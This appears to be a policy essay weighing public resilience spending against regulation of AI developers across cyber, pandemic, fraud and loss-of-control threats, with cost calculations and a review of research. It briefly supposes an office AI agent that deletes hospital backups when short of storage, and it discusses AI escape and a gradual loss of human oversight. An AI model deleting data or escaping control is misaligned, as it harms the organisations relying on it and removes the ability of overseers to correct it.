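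In Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, an assessor chooses a type of risk, selects indicators of a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and fills them in from statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion. For cyber attacks, the indicators could include how much the country relies on digital services (vulnerability), how many organisations install software updates (coping capacity) and how many specialists are in training (adaptive capacity). The framework also covers state capacity, using measures such as tax revenue as a share of the economy and the impartiality of public services.

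The assessor then has to decide how much weight to give each indicator. If hospitals and passwords count equally, a country with excellent hospitals and weak passwords will get a middling score that doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt a total for Australia, since they meant the trial mainly to reveal practical problems, such as data availability. They found a useful source for health, the Global Health Security Index, but no cyber security index with equally detailed data.

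Even the health index has a mixed record. In 2019 it ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for countries' age structures and for unreported deaths, and found that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths overall, although the United States remained an exception. Indicators of this kind are therefore somewhat informative, but a country can score well and still respond badly.

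*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, published in August 2026, adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. A company adds to society's vulnerability when more essential services rely on its agents. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice and stop a failing agent, and to adaptive capacity by looking for faults and publishing what it learns. The paper applies this to Microsoft's public documents, which can show which tools Microsoft offers but not whether customers such as hospitals have switched them on.

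This approach could still improve how people judge company donations. A company might give a laboratory free credits while making power stations dependent on its agents, and a fair account would include both. The paper also warns that "resilience" could become a buzzword that shifts responsibility from companies to the people who have to adjust.

Experiments would give better evidence than scores. A government that can't fund every hospital at once could choose at random which ones to fund first, then compare them with those still waiting. But actual attacks are too rare to be a useful measure. If 5% of hospitals normally suffer a serious attack each year and the funding halves that, researchers would need about 900 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. England has only a little over 200 NHS trusts, which run its hospitals and many other health services.

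Researchers could get an answer much sooner by simulating attacks. If hired testers could break into 60% of unfunded trusts and 40% of funded ones, about 95 trusts in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could use similar tests elsewhere, for example by placing fake orders with DNA suppliers or timing how long an agency takes to act on a report about a rogue AI agent. Britain's £24 million for public services would suit such a trial well because it is too little to reach every school, hospital and council at once, so those still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

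## How resilience and developer regulation affect each other

A trial might show that security funding halves an attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital. How much money this saves depends partly on AI developers' safeguards, which reduce the same losses.

In the earlier example of AI-assisted extortion, the expected harm was £100 million a year (the number of capable actors, times the chance that each attacks, times the chance of success, times the average loss). A rule for developers that halves the number of capable actors saves £50 million, as do better logins that halve the chance of success. Doing both saves £75 million, because the second measure halves only the £50 million of harm that remains after the first.

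Each measure therefore still halves the remaining harm, but once the other is in place it saves £25 million instead of £50 million. In that sense they are partial substitutes, and whether to pay for both depends on the price:

| Yearly cost of each measure | Net gain from one | Net gain from both |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £40 million | £55 million |
| £20 million | £30 million | £35 million |
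| £30 million | £20 million | £15 million |

If the expected harm were £1 billion a year, the second measure would save £250 million and be worth buying at any of these prices. So people who think AI is very dangerous have good reason to want both measures, while those who expect modest harm can reasonably choose only the cheaper one.

### Delay, disclosure and access

This calculation assumes that neither measure changes how well the other works. In practice they often do. Suppose a rule lengthens the time before a new hacking capability becomes widely available from four months to eight. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of an adaptation buffer, the benefit depends on how fast defenders work:

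| Systems protected each month | Average exposure with a 4-month delay | With an 8-month delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.2 months | 17.6 months | 17% |
| 5% | 6.4 months | 3.6 months | 44% |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 0.2 months | 89% |

The rule on developers gives the slowest defenders the most extra time, but their systems are still exposed for nearly 18 months. The rule removes most of the danger when defenders are fast.

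Information from developers complements resilience spending even more clearly. Suppose a health ministry can afford to fix one of five weak points in its hospitals this year, and new AI models are about to make one of the five easy to exploit, which would cause £50 million in losses. If the ministry guesses, it has a one in five chance of choosing correctly, so it saves £10 million on average. If a developer's test results identify the weak point, the ministry saves the full £50 million. The disclosure is therefore worth £40 million to the ministry, but it would be worth nothing if the ministry had no budget for repairs.

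This helps explain why Bernardi and colleagues, who make the case for adaptation, direct several of their nine recommendations at AI companies. They want companies to test models with governments and outside experts before release, and to report their development plans and the risks. Information about society's defences is also useful to developers. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should know how well hospitals would cope. Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to inform AI risk management. Better defences could make some open releases acceptable that would otherwise be too dangerous.

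In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports a requirement to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security a model bypasses during development or testing, if the model then reaches protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI published this on 9 September, one day before it notified Australia's Medicare agency of a breach that had happened in June.

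A badly received rule could also reduce what defenders learn. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that on 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Reynolds fears that Britain could lose access to the newest models. Officials also worry that a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American systems, and with it the chance to warn British defenders. The worry has some basis, since Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep that access.

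The same negotiations can support the opposite conclusion. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Which conclusion is right depends on whether companies would give up British customers to avoid a test. The EU already has the power to evaluate models, so its experience over the next few years should provide some evidence.

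### Why the developer may be the cheapest place to act

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", should bear its cost. *AI and the law* (2024) explains that society then gets its precautions at the lowest cost. Calabresi was writing about liability, but a government can use the same idea to decide who should have a legal duty.

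Suppose an AI agent for office work sometimes deletes backups when it runs short of storage, and its developer could fix the fault for £2 million. If 5,000 hospitals each spent £2,000 on keeping the agent away from their backups, they would spend £10 million, and some would make mistakes. The developer would probably also notice the fault sooner, because it can compare reports from all its customers, while each hospital sees only its own.

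*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies which found that developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, meaning the parties that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. However, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the harm from false statements by AI systems and find that whether it is better to hold developers or operators liable may vary as the technology improves. Holding operators liable is worthwhile only if it leads them to monitor the system. For example, a hospital that can't see what its AI agent is doing would pay damages but be unable to prevent the harm.

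A developer that could prevent harm cheaply may still not do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers several possible reasons, including the race for market share, safety research that also benefits competitors, and overconfident founders. These are arguments for giving developers a legal duty to prevent such harm.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a less obvious reason to include developers in safety rules. In its mathematical model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it, say for hospitals. Each chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. Suppose, using invented scores, that without any rule the developer brings the product's safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The government then requires the specialist, but not the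 developer, to ensure a score of at least 9. The developer can now stop at 4, because it knows the specialist has to reach 9 anyway. The finished product scores 9 instead of 10, so the rule has made it less safe.

In the model, this happens only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached without a rule, and never when the rule covers the developer alone. Well-chosen standards for both can improve safety and leave both companies better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must meet its own standard.

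The model is about companies that earn money from the same product. A hospital that defends itself against a criminal's use of Claude shares no revenue with Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence about cyber defence in general. The result is more relevant to rules for companies that build AI into hospital equipment or power grids.

### Threats with many sources

The backup fault was in one product, but criminals might be able to choose among many AI models to write malicious software. If there were 20 such models, putting a £2 million safeguard on each would cost £40 million, four times the £10 million the hospitals would spend. Protecting the hospitals is cheaper if more than five models need the safeguard. The safeguards would also lose much of their value if another developer published a model without one, while the hospitals' defences would not.

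There have been many developers for some time. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Britain can inspect its own hospitals much more easily than it can inspect foreign developers. The committee still wants rules for developers, along with criminal penalties for misuse, legal remedies for victims and an international convention.

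### Whether preparing for harm weakens the will to prevent it

People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay for part of the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. Resilience could have a similar effect if voters stopped demanding safer models once hospitals could withstand attacks, or if AI companies used public defences as a reason to spend less on safeguards.

Government spending on resilience can be wasteful if it weakens a developer's incentive to make its products safer. Suppose a developer is liable for £50 million a year in expected losses and could remove the danger with a £30 million safeguard. Buying the safeguard saves it money. But if the government spends £20 million on defences that halve the losses, the developer would rather pay the remaining £25 million than buy the safeguard, and the total cost rises from £30 million to £45 million. Requiring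 the safeguard by law would avoid this. Governments should therefore check what developers would do anyway before paying to protect people from their products.

The evidence on voters comes mainly from climate policy, where "mitigation" means cutting greenhouse gas emissions and "adaptation" means preparing for a changed climate, for example by building sea walls. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes two opposing predictions. Talking about adaptation might reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem manageable, or it might increase support by showing people how much adaptation costs.

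Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments for *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* In the first, people read a news article about an irrigation technology, which some versions presented as a way to save resources or reduce emissions and another as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

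Later research is consistent with this. In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to adapt to climate change, others watched one presenting them as a way to limit it, and a control group watched no video. The adaptation video increased support for Norway's agreement to cut farm emissions, while the mitigation video had no clear effect. Neither video led more farmers to plant cover crops, judging by their later subsidy applications. The paper also describes five earlier experiments across four countries. In two of those experiments, thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to mitigation.

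In surveys, the same people also tend to support both adaptation and emission cuts, according to *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015). This is weaker evidence, because people who worry about climate change may favour anything that might help. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two experiments in which American adults' preference for adaptation depended on their party and on how the researchers described adaptation. A politician whose voters dislike emission cuts might therefore offer sea walls instead, even if hearing about sea walls doesn't change anyone's mind about emissions.

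Climate research gives little support to the fear that resilience would make the public complacent. But these studies tested citizens and farmers, and AI companies and legislators have different incentives. People may also find AI less familiar or more frightening than drought. Researchers could cheaply test whether the finding holds for AI by telling some people about better hospital defences and then asking everyone whether they support rules for developers.

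Fear of moral hazard can do damage. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player acting as the policymaker. Expecting others to do less made mitigation worse. A government that refused to protect hospitals in order to keep pressure on AI companies would put patients at risk for a benefit that might not exist.

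### What companies and officials have argued

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI called an "AI resilience ecosystem" essential. It also wanted most developers, and almost all uses of the models of the time, to face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and it opposed a patchwork of 50 state laws. OpenAI didn't argue that resilience made regulation unnecessary, but legislators who didn't want to regulate developers could have used the paper to justify their position.

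The company's position then changed. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed national rules based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI and a resilience plan across the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the proposal came out the same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In September, Lehane called for compulsory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. Three covered AI auditors, outside assessments and protections for children. The fourth, a resilience measure, would make DNA suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers follow federal screening standards. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in what models can do.

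OpenAI's record since June 2026 counts against the idea that AI companies support resilience only to avoid regulation, though OpenAI still has interests of its own. A single national standard would be easier for it to follow than many state laws, and companies that help write a rule can make it fit what they already do.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants also blur the distinction between resilience and regulation. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The programme covers biology, cyber security, young people and the safety of AI models, and Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate those models. Funding such institutions would help outsiders check AI developers, so it would be wrong to cite the whole $130 million as an alternative to regulation.

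Governments have also combined resilience with light regulation. The US administration ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws while proposing to override state AI laws. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing six weeks after Britain announced its AI package. Security accounted for £415 million of the package's £621 million in itemised spending, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). But Reynolds cited access to models and competition between the United States and China, and American officials have mostly talked about innovation, so these cases are poor evidence that spending on resilience caused either government to reject regulation.

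Another British minister has defended doing both. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. Narayan recalled that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because nobody could enforce them until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AI policy also needs expert staff, and the same people at AISI could help enforce a testing rule and warn hospitals about what the tests found.

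### The two approaches against four threats

| Threat and approach | Speed | Coverage | Cost | Enforceability | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack: developer regulation | Fast once a company detects misuse | Attackers who use regulated models | Falls on a few companies, and on defenders whose requests the models refuse | Weak for foreign and open-weight models | Many attackers gain the capability at once |
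| Cyber attack: resilience | Days for an urgent repair, years for old systems | Attackers with any model or none | Spread over thousands of organisations | Good for domestic hospitals and utilities, if inspectors have time | Some organisations lose data or services |
| Engineered pandemic: developer regulation | Fast for closed models | Only attacks that need help from a regulated model | Modest, but can hinder research | Very weak after a developer publishes the weights | One attacker may be enough |
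| Engineered pandemic: resilience | Months for screening, years for ventilation | Natural outbreaks as well, except for screening | High, but shared with ordinary public health | Good for domestic DNA suppliers | The disease spreads until another defence slows it |
| Mass fraud: developer regulation | Slow, because criminals already have capable models | Small | Low for text filters, higher for identity checks | Weak | Losses continue much as before |
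| Mass fraud: resilience | About a year for banks to respond to a new rule | Most domestic transfers | £44–56 million a year for British banks | Good, because banks need a licence | Victims lose money, which banks can often repay |
| Loss of control: developer regulation | Can apply before the system exists | The few companies most likely to build such a system | Slower research and releases | Depends on access to what happens inside companies | Possibly irreversible |
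| Loss of control: resilience | Only after someone detects the escape | Systems weaker than the response | Very high if a shutdown is necessary | Good for domestic networks, poor for copies abroad | Possibly irreversible |

A few months of delay can be valuable against cyber attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. But a country that repairs its systems very slowly should probably spend its next pound on repairs. In the earlier table, repairing 5% of systems a month instead of 2% cuts average exposure by 70% with no extra delay, while doubling the delay cuts it by only 17%.

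The possible loss from an engineered pandemic is large enough to justify both investing in resilience and regulating AI developers. If such a pandemic has a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would cost a country £500 billion, the expected harm is £1 billion a year. If one measure halves that harm, a second that halves the remainder saves another £250 million a year, which is more than the £165 million Britain has given its biosecurity initiative.

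Fraud is the best case for putting resilience first. Criminals don't need this year's best model to write a convincing fake message from a bank, and they can keep using an old one they have downloaded. Rules for developers may still help with particular tools, such as software that copies a person's voice, but a bank can stop a payment whichever tool the criminal used.

The risk of a sudden loss of control is the strongest reason to start with the developer, because the developer can test and contain a dangerous system before anyone else is exposed to it.

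Bernardi and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control. Companies, ministries and armies hand over more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee the important ones, even though no AI system has escaped. A developer could do little about this, since each customer decides for itself how much to delegate. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limits on automation in high-stakes work, compulsory human approval for some decisions, and government powers to remove a harmful AI system from an important role, much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. Those rules would apply to a bank or a defence ministry, whichever company had built its AI.
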